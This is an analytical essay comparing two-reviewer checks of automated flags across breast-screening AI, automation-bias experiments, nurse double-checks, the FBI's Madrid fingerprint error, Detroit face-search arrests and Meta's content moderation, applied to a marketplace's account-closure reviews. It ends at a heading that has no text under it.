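In England, two readers examine each woman's mammogram, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests, which is the equivalent of escalating a violation. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women screened this way. The screening centres recalled 45,768 of them and found cancer in 9,656, so about four in five recalls were false alarms.

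Some breast-screening programmes recall a woman if either reader wants to, so a second reader adds escalations. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. They found that second readers, who did not know the first reader's verdict, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The marketplace's second reviewer can only release cases, so evidence that double reading finds more cancers is not evidence that a two-reviewer rule protects honest sellers.

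A third arrangement sends every scan flagged by either reader to a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the patient. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German version in which software could also send scans to this meeting, even if both human readers had passed them.

### When only the software flags a scan

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, used the same arrangement. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result, and a flag from either radiologist or the software sent the scan to a consensus discussion. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, breaks down the results by who raised the flag. The last column is the product of the two before it.

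| Who flagged the scan | Share recalled | Share of recalls with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The consensus readers dismissed 95% of the scans that only the software had flagged. They were three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her scan, although far fewer of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. In both cases one of three readers, counting the software, had flagged the scan, so the consensus readers seem to have given a colleague's flag more weight than the software's.

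The 22% does not prove that they were too suspicious of the software, because recalling only its most alarming flags would produce a high cancer rate among the recalled women however poor the other flags were. The last column is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the software, with 10 cancers per 1,000 flags against 5. Part of that lead came from cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of the software's recalls and 3.07% of a single radiologist's.

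The dismissed flags may have included more cancers. The Swedish researchers planned to check this later by counting the cancers that appeared between screenings. In the German results, subtraction gives 861 scans that the software alone sent to the consensus meeting, which recalled 149 of the women (17%) and found 10 cancers. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 flags, close to the Swedish figure, although the German readers recalled nearly four times as large a share of the women. The Swedish readers may therefore have missed few cancers by recalling a smaller share, but ten cases in a different population can't establish that.

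Radiologists also have specific reasons to doubt such software, and at least some of their distrust was justified. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 12 of 21 readers said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits). Lehnen and colleagues found no cancer among the scans their software had flagged only for calcifications with lower suspicion scores.

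The third row of the Swedish table covers scans that both radiologists flagged but the software passed. The consensus readers recalled more than half of these women, but only one recall in 40 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in four when the software and one radiologist flagged the scan. Two people with similar training can flag the same harmless shadow, and a second opinion was much more useful when it came from a reader that makes different mistakes.

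This evidence does not show that reviewers generally resist AI flags. Before the Swedish consensus readers considered a scan flagged only by the AI, two radiologists had examined it without knowing the software's result and had found nothing suspicious. At the marketplace, the AI flag comes first, so reviewers have no earlier human decision clearing the account.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

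Radiologists behave differently when they see a suggested rating from the start. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

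Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. If radiologists made these errors independently, two inexperienced ones would both misjudge 64% of the scans with wrong suggestions, and two very experienced ones would both misjudge 30%.

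The gap may exaggerate the effect of the suggestions, because it comes from comparing different scans, some of which may have been harder than others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of 40 scans.

The errors most relevant to flag review are those where the AI suggested that a scan was more suspicious than it was. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions more than the other two groups did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, measured the same kind of error against a baseline without AI. On some scans, the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only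 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings under each condition, so the differences are rough estimates. They still suggest that a pair should include at least one person with long experience, which both reviewers at the marketplace may lack.

A later experiment with real software complicates this. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 scans where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on the 14 healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked, the share they correctly passed rose from 21% to 39%.

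So the absence of marks misled experienced readers, while the software's false marks seemed to do no harm. One possible reason is that the marks came with suspicion scores, and a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan on which the software had placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked this scan for recall without the software, but only two did with it. A score as high as the marketplace's 93 would be very unlikely to reassure a reviewer.

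The readers may also have been unusually ready to suspect cancer, because 40 of the 60 women had it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a large effect of this kind. Radiologists in ordinary screening had correctly cleared 96% of 379 healthy scans. When other radiologists read the same scans in a test where half of the women had cancer, they cleared only 67%, or 85% with AI support. In both experiments, the software may have improved specificity mainly by correcting excess suspicion that the test had created.

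The readers' gaze rested on the scans with false marks for slightly shorter periods than before. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interpret this as quicker and more superficial review.

Tests that focus on wrong suggestions also leave out most of what such software does. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas.

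### Seeing the first reader's verdict

English screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. No software flag is involved, so the comparison isolates one person's influence on another. Cooper and colleagues estimated that when the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first reader's decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding that decision made no difference to how often the second reader did.

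Those percentages mix women with cancer and women without it. The published counts allow a rough separation, by subtracting the cancers that both readers had flagged from all the cases where both wanted a recall:

| | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader also recalled, no cancer found | 55% | 62% |
| Second reader also recalled, cancer found | 96% | 97% |
| Correlation between readers' verdicts on women with no cancer found | 0.56 | 0.62 |

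By this count, at least until arbitration, second readers stopped 45% of the first reader's false recalls when they could not see the first reader's verdict and 38% when they could. They agreed to recall nearly all the cancers the first reader had recalled. The count somewhat overstates that share, because it treats a cancer that arbitration wrongly dismissed as a false recall.

Even when second readers could not see the first reader's verdict, they agreed with 55% of the first reader's false recalls. Independent readers would have agreed with about 4%, because second readers recalled about 4% of all the women in whom screening found no cancer. Most of the agreement must come from the scans themselves, since some healthy breasts look suspicious to everyone, and hiding the verdict removed only a small part of it. The correlation could be lower among cases that software has already selected,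 because the clearly innocent cases that everyone passes would be missing.

The centres did not choose at random whether to hide the first reader's decision from the second. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when their decision was hidden, which suggests that the centres or their patients differed. Cooper and colleagues found a similar drop in final recalls within six centres that used both methods, which makes the result more credible but doesn't prove that hiding the decision caused the drop.

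The effect of hiding the verdict depends on what happens after a disagreement. In England, where disagreements go to arbitration, the final recall rate was 3.96% with hidden verdicts and 4.16% with visible ones, and cancer detection was about the same. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in which every disagreement led to a recall. In that study, hiding the verdict raised the share of cancers detected from 76% to 83%, but also false recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. At the marketplace, where a disagreement releases the case, hiding the verdict should instead lower both true and false escalations.

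In north-east Scotland, second readers could choose whether to see the first reader's opinion and name. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 cases read by 11 people and found that the two readers agreed more often when the first was the more experienced. The researchers could not tell which second readers had looked at the first reader's opinion or name. Pairs that agreed more often did not detect measurably fewer cancers, but with 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs, the study could have detected only a large effect.

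A first verdict from software also seems to influence second readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, software acting as first reader wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy women, compared with 15.5% for radiologists in the same role. The second readers then wrongly recalled 20.5% of healthy women after the software and 16.4% after a radiologist. If the cases were otherwise similar, about a third of the software's extra false flags remained after the second reading.

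### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This practice doesn't involve AI either, but it shows what can happen to a two-person rule on a busy ward. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. To find errors, a reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

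The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently checked 36 of them (1.0%). For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, and for the remaining 6.5% it was incomplete or missing. An auditor who only counted signatures would have concluded that nurses nearly always followed the rule.

Doses with a required double check had 11% lower odds of containing an error, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). A moderate benefit is still possible, especially as only 231 doses lacked a full check. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checking works. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

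When the rules did not require a second check, nurses chose to do one for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may check more carefully when they have their own reason to, or the nurses who volunteered for extra checks may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies give no clearer answer. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. Only three of the 13 reported whether or how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines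 after a double check and 2.98 after a single one. Its researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically, though the same 29% reduction in wrongful closures would probably matter to a marketplace.

The reasons for primed checking are mostly practical. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which draws on observations of children's wards, describes it as a way to obtain two signatures when staff and time are short, and calls it "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also cite interruptions and crowded medicine rooms, and note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. They recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations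 and providing enough staff to do them.

Reviewers can miss an error even when they check the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the mistake, much like the students who opened contradictory readings in the space-capsule experiment.

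### Applying the medical results to flags

Second reviewers at the marketplace would probably stop a smaller share of false cases than the 45% of false recalls that blind second readers stopped in England. English readers are extensively trained and must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and biopsies and later cancers can reveal their mistakes. They also expect to reject cases, because about 84% of the women whom first readers wanted to recall had no cancer that screening could find. At the marketplace, only about one in eight cases that reach the second reviewer is false.

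Because cancer is rare, an AI flag is also weaker evidence in screening than at the marketplace, where 80% of flags are true. A radiologist can dismiss most AI-only flags and usually be right, but a marketplace reviewer who did the same would clear hundreds of thieves a month. The Swedish readers' scepticism is therefore a poor guide to how reviewers would or should treat software that is usually correct.

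Most flag-review operations also have no equivalent of the consensus meeting, where people who know that the two readers disagreed look at the case again. Some English centres even arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, which gives them a chance to catch an error both readers made. At the marketplace, the review ends once two reviewers confirm the flag.

A recall is also only a request for more tests, which clear about four out of five of the women recalled in England. The seller had no such stage between the second confirmation and the loss of his account. Asking him for proof of postage while the money was on hold would have served the same purpose as those tests.

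## Fingerprint and face searches: two examiners after a computer match

Police laboratories apply a two-reviewer rule to computer matches, and official investigators have examined one of its failures in unusual detail. An examiner marks features on a fingerprint from a crime scene, and a program searches a database for prints with a similar arrangement. The program returns a ranked list of 10 or 20 scored candidates. The examiner compares them with the crime-scene print and may declare a match. A second examiner must verify the match before the laboratory reports it.

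Being on this list is a much weaker flag than the marketplace's score of 93. The program returns the closest prints it can find even when the right person isn't in the database, so nearly all candidates are false matches, and examiners expect to reject them. The second examiner is more like the marketplace's second reviewer, because she sees one candidate whom a colleague has already accepted.

### The fingerprint on the Madrid bag

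On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of the fingerprints on it to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, searched for one of the prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. He decided it matched the fourth of the 20 candidates the search returned, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield.

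Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, asked John Massey to verify the match. Massey was a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who still worked for the laboratory on contract. He knew that Green had identified Mayfield. He waited for the original inked prints before making his comparison, and then agreed with Green. Wieners also looked at the prints and agreed.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. He spent two weeks in custody. A court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, agreed with the FBI on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

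Four experienced people had made the same mistake about the same two prints. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, which investigated the case, attributed it mainly to an unusual similarity between the prints, which shared as many as ten features. The similarity was less of a coincidence than it seems, because the computer had searched for prints that resembled the Madrid print. If only one finger in 100 million resembled it this closely, a database with all ten fingers of 47 million people would still contain about five such fingers. Daoud was not in the database, so none of the candidates on the computer's list was the correct match.

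After finding ten similar features, the examiners were misled into seeing others in the blurred parts of the Madrid print that were really only in Mayfield's. They also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, and they decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. Wieners told investigators that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation.

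Automation bias explains only part of this error. Some members of an international panel that reviewed it thought overconfidence in the search system had contributed. But the computer had ranked three other people above Mayfield, and Green studied the prints closely instead of taking the top candidate. All four men also had the decisive evidence in front of them, whereas the marketplace reviewers did not open theirs.

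### What the second examiner knew

Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so nobody else knows how he reached his conclusion. Several colleagues said he would not have let Green's verdict influence him, and investigators found no sign that he hurried. The Inspector General concluded that there was too little evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because Moses made the same mistake without having to worry about offending FBI colleagues.

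Moses's mistake suggests that the error didn't depend on fear of contradicting a colleague. But the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification, so he too knew its conclusion, and we can't tell from his agreement what an expert who didn't know it would have decided. Wieners admitted that knowing Green's and Massey's conclusions had biased his review, because he thought highly of both examiners.

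FBI examiners said that verifiers almost never declined to confirm a match. Wieners had not had to settle any disputes since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General suggested two possible reasons. The first examiners may have been careful because they knew that someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have been catching very few errors. As with the marketplace's logs, the rate of agreement doesn't show which is true.

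Two other FBI examiners looked at the Mayfield prints informally, and both noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other was worried about the upper left part and thought he might have mentioned it to Green in passing. Neither was the official verifier, and their doubts had no effect on the report.

On 13 April, Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, even though they knew the FBI's verdict, so reviewers who know an earlier verdict don't always agree with it. The Spanish police also had a reason to be sceptical, since the other suspects were Moroccans living locally and an American seemed out of place. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident".

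By then the FBI's examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. They had not known this when they made the match. The Inspector General concluded that this knowledge had probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the match.

At the marketplace, a single rejection releases the seller. In the Mayfield case, a national police laboratory rejected the match, which led to a meeting in Madrid, and the FBI arrested Mayfield two weeks after the meeting. The two examiners had already failed, and the FBI's way of handling disagreement then failed too.

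The case can't show how often either failure happens. This error came to light because Spanish police found the man who had left the print. When nobody finds the real source, a wrong match may go undetected and be left out of any count of errors.

### What the FBI changed

In 2004, examiners could choose their own verifiers and consult them during the check. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could ask someone else and leave no record of the refusal. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes two kinds of verification that replaced this system:

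| | Verification in 2004 | Ordinary verification in 2011 | Blind verification in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the verifier | Often the first examiner | A supervisor | A supervisor, from another team |
| First examiner's verdict | Known | Known | Hidden |
| Conclusions checked | Matches only | Matches only | Matches, exclusions and inconclusive results |
| Record of the check | A signature | Notes and marked photographs | Notes and marked photographs |

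The laboratory requires blind verification when an examiner has reached a conclusion about only one print, because a false match is most likely then. The Mayfield match would have qualified for blind verification. If the examiner's conclusion is a match, it also goes to an ordinary verifier. Blind verifiers receive plain photographs instead of images from the search screen, so they aren't told that a computer proposed the candidate. Examiners said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion from the package.

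This hides both the colleague's verdict and the machine's. To do the same, the marketplace would have to mix unflagged accounts into the queue. The FBI first tried to create decoy cases, but found this difficult and slow. It then used real cases in which the first examiner had found no match, and limited blind verification to the riskiest conclusions. A marketplace could similarly hide verdicts only for the accounts where a wrongful closure would do the most harm.

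Blind verification might not have saved Mayfield, because a blind verifier would have compared the same two confusingly similar prints. Another reform addresses the error more directly: examiners must now analyse the crime-scene print and record what they see before they look at any candidate's print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they must mark it on a separate photograph. These rules make it harder for either examiner to "find" a feature in a blurred print merely because they have just seen it in a clear one.

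After its original investigation, the Inspector General thought there was a strong possibility that written notes would have made Green and Massey notice more of the differences. It also warned that the laboratory would need many more staff or fewer cases to keep such notes.

All the examiners interviewed for the 2011 review had disagreed with a verifier at least a few times. This suggests that people had become more willing to object, but it doesn't show how many false matches they stopped or how many true ones they rejected. Examiners who disagree still discuss the case with each other first. The Inspector General had recommended giving disputed prints to new examiners instead, because one person might talk the other into agreeing.

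### Does the computer's ranking sway examiners?

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's place on the computer's list of possible matches affects examiners. They added 160 crime-scene prints to the ordinary work of each of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom.

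The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27%, so they were not simply approving every candidate the computer returned. They also declared 49 false matches. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match, though at most one could be correct, probably because someone clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were likely errors of judgment.

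The examiners correctly identified 1,330 true matches, so roughly one in 28 of all the matches they declared was false, or one in 112 without the likely slips. A second examiner reviewing every declared match would have seen false ones at about the same rate. At either rate, the low-prevalence effect could lead her to miss them.

The share of false matches in police work could be higher. Dror and Wertheim warn against treating their figures as an error rate, because they drew candidates from a database of only about 3,000 people, which would contain few close look-alikes. Most real searches also find no match, so examiners have more chances to declare a false match for every true one.

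The false matches were concentrated in the first two places on the list, which may be because the computer puts the most similar prints there. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because the same pattern appeared when the true match was further down. Their argument is weak, because the wrong candidate at the top may still have been more similar than the other wrong ones.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers shuffled some of the lists, so that a higher position no longer meant a closer likeness. False matches still clustered near the top in all the lists taken together, and on the shorter lists they were more common after shuffling. But there were only 31 false matches, and the published analysis does not include a separate test of the shuffled lists.

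In the first experiment, examiners also spent more time on the true match when it was at the top of the list. When they made the comparison quickly, they were more likely to miss a true match lower down than one at the top. This difference shrank when they took longer.

Nobody verified these examiners' decisions, so the experiments can't show whether a second person would have caught the false matches. But they support the FBI's decision to give blind verifiers photographs, because a second examiner who works from the search screen sees the same candidate at the top and may make the same mistake even without knowing what her colleague decided.

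Dror and Wertheim also cite *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009), which concluded that information about a case can bias some fingerprint specialists. A slight bias in either direction won't change the verdict on a very clear print, but it can when the examiner is close to the borderline. Hiding the first examiner's verdict from the second should therefore help most with poor prints.

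### Two people under the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two reviewers for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. According to the text reproduced by Bluenote Logic, a compliance firm, the system's user may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

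The provision does not expressly require hiding the first person's verdict from the second. "Separately" could mean that each person must examine the evidence, or that neither may know what the other decided. The first reading fits the wording better. The FBI's ordinary verifiers work separately in the usual sense, because they make their own comparison and keep their own notes, even though they know the first examiner's conclusion. A regulator could still argue for the stricter reading, because under Article 14 overseers should also be aware of automation bias.

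Under either reading, the two people would normally know that the system had produced the identification, because they have to verify one "resulting from the system".

A rule worded this way would not have protected Mayfield, because it specifies who must confirm an identification but not how they must check it. Green and Massey were both competent and trained, and both examined the prints and confirmed the match.

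The two-person requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A shop that used such a system could not rely on this exception, but a police force might, even though its mistakes can lead to an arrest.

### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), a written directive, requires an examiner who finds a lead in a face search to corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and to get their written sign-off. According to a later presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024), an analyst checks that the request is allowed, runs the search and compares the faces. If she finds a possible candidate, a second analyst reviews the results, and then a supervisor does. Because a case reaches the second analyst only if the first has found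 a candidate, the second review is not blind.

An approved match is only supposed to be a lead. According to the Detroit Police Department's outline of the procedure (2021), the report to the detective must state that the match is not a positive identification and that further investigation must establish any connection to the crime.

Robert Williams's case, the best known of the city's wrongful arrests, is a poor test of the two-examiner rule. The software wrongly linked his driving-licence photo to a shoplifter, and police arrested him in January 2020. White (2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000.

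Detroit police told Michigan Public that they created a policy with three independent sign-offs "following the incident" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). But according to the ACLU of Maryland, the directive took effect on 19 September 2019, which was before Williams's arrest. The most likely explanation is that the search came first, then the directive, then the arrest. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says that the city had no policy when police used the technology in his case. If so, no rule required a second examiner to check that match.

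Detroit police wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, more than three years after the directive. If examiners followed it, two of them and a supervisor approved a lead to the wrong woman. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the department changed its rules on face searches and photo line-ups after her arrest. The department's revised directive, *Facial Recognition* (2023), added more oversight by supervisors and further investigation to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

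The examiners had to decide whether a face was similar enough to be worth investigating. An innocent person's face can be that similar, so a wrong lead doesn't prove that they did their job badly. The more serious failure came later, when police treated the lead as evidence.

### From a lead to a line-up

According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, each wrongful arrest from a face search in Detroit involved a photo line-up based solely on the software's lead. The ACLU represented Williams, so it is not neutral, but the city accepted restrictions on such line-ups.

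A witness at a line-up can repeat the software's mistake without having seen its result. Suppose a witness with a vague memory picks whichever of six photographs looks most like the culprit. If police suspected an innocent man for an unrelated reason, such as owning a car like the culprit's, the witness would pick him about one time in six. If they suspected him because software found his face the closest in a large database, the witness would pick him far more often, because the resemblance that misled the software would also mislead the witness. The detective would then have two apparent identifications based on one resemblance.

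Adding a third or fourth examiner would do little about this, because each would be judging the same resemblance. The settlement in Williams's lawsuit instead requires different evidence. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They may not hold a line-up based on a face-search lead unless independent and reliable evidence also links the suspect to the crime.

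The marketplace could adopt a similar rule. To close an account, it would need the score, two reviewers' confirmations, and some fact that played no part in the score, such as a complaint from the account's real owner.

The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires both examiners and investigators to complete forms for every face search. The police must train officers in the risks of face recognition and tell defence lawyers when a case involved it. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

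Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit that they used facial recognition 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, which implies about 100 uses in 2023. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The other eight may have failed because the software found no suitable candidates or because an examiner rejected the ones it found, so we can't tell from this figure how strict the second examiners were.

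The department also said that it had no figures on how often face searches had led to an arrest or a conviction, so nobody can calculate a rate from the known wrongful arrests. The settlement could provide some of the missing data, because it requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. An auditor who recorded who had approved each lead, what other evidence police had and whether the suspect was the right person could begin to estimate how often two examiners approve the wrong face.

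## Content moderation and account enforcement

Detroit police made about 100 face searches in 2023, few enough for two examiners and a supervisor to look at every lead. Social media companies handle far more cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed millions of posts and other items every day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). At 30 seconds each, a second review of one million removals would take more than 1,000 people a full eight-hour shift. Meta therefore gives only some cases a second review, and its software helps decide which.

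### How a flagged post reaches a person

Meta's software can remove a post by itself or send it to a reviewer. Language models also take some posts out of the review queue when Meta is highly confident that they break no rule. This gives reviewers more time for the rest, but the harmless posts still in the queue are the ones the language models couldn't clear, and people may find them hard to judge too.

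Meta has two channels for a further check that don't depend on the user. General Secondary Review adds a review before the company acts, and HIPO is used to find mistakes after a removal. In one case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, a post received neither check. According to the decision text published by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the post did not go through General Secondary Review. It entered the HIPO channel after its removal, but nobody reviewed it again. Meta had limited review capacity for that market, and its software had given other posts a higher priority.

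Using software to decide which removals people review first could undermine the second review. If one program wrongly removes a post, a similar program may misclassify it in the same way and give it low priority. People would then mostly review the mistakes that software can detect.

Meta gives some users more protection through a programme called cross-check, which provides secondary review for posts by listed people and organisations, including human rights defenders and users who matter to its business. The Oversight Board recommended keeping business considerations out of reviews of posts with human rights or public interest implications. It also said the team in charge should not report to staff who handle public policy or government relations. Meta agreed to implement this recommendation only in part.

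If a post stays down, its owner can usually appeal. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta makes an exception for extreme safety concerns, and it sometimes restores posts without an appeal.

### Meta's extra layers of review

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for somebody to report a post. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him calling this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

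Meta then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes. It also gave other classifiers more information and raised the confidence its software needed before removing anything. In some cases, it began to require "multiple layers of review" before a removal. This resembles a two-reviewer rule, although a layer need not be a human reviewer.

Meta's later reports give these results. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to violating content.

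| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since late 2024 | Facebook: up from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began | Facebook: up because of changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide, under 10% of Facebook removals and under 13% of Instagram removals | Up on both, largely because staff labelled samples differently |
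| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief doubling of wrongful removals caused by a bug | Facebook: down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% |
| First half of 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals and 8% of Instagram removals | Up by 0.05 percentage points on both because of real-world events |

The second row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the third from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the fourth from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the last from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

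These figures don't isolate the effect of the extra layers of review, because Meta introduced them alongside the other changes. Its integrity reports don't include how many removals went through several layers, or how often a later reviewer stopped one.

Another weakness of the US figures is that they give the number of mistakes but not the number of removals. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the number of wrongful removals rises when the company removes more, even if its accuracy stays the same. The number falls when Meta removes less, and it removed less in early 2025 across a range of policy areas.

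This effect may have been large. If the share of US removals that were mistaken fell from 15%, the midpoint of Meta's estimate for December 2024, to the 10% it later reported worldwide, that alone would have cut mistakes by a third. To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have had to remove about 62% fewer posts. This calculation is rough because the December estimate left out large spam attacks and the United States may differ from the rest of the world. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that even after the cuts, Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

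Better software can also reduce false flags before any person sees them. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in early tests with partners the classifier flagged 48% fewer images and still found the same number of abusive ones. If the older software had flagged 100 images, 40 of them abusive, the new classifier would flag 52, and the false flags would fall from 60 to 12. A second reviewer would have to be extremely accurate to clear 48 false flags without also clearing some of the 40 abusive images.

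Something similar may be happening at Instagram, where the share of removals that were wrong fell from nearly 13% to about 8% while Meta was introducing more advanced AI models. The Oversight Board's co-chairs say these models might help protect against wrongful removals (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Meta expects to need less human review in areas that are easy to automate, so its removals could become more accurate while fewer people check them.

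Meta's measure of how accurately it removes posts depends on paired review. Staff label a sample of removed posts as violating or not, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third as tiebreaker. If both wrongly approve a removal, Meta counts it as correct. For example, if 15 of 100 sampled removals were wrong and the labellers recognised only 10, Meta would report 90% accuracy when the true figure was 85%.

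### Judging posts beside a classifier's verdict

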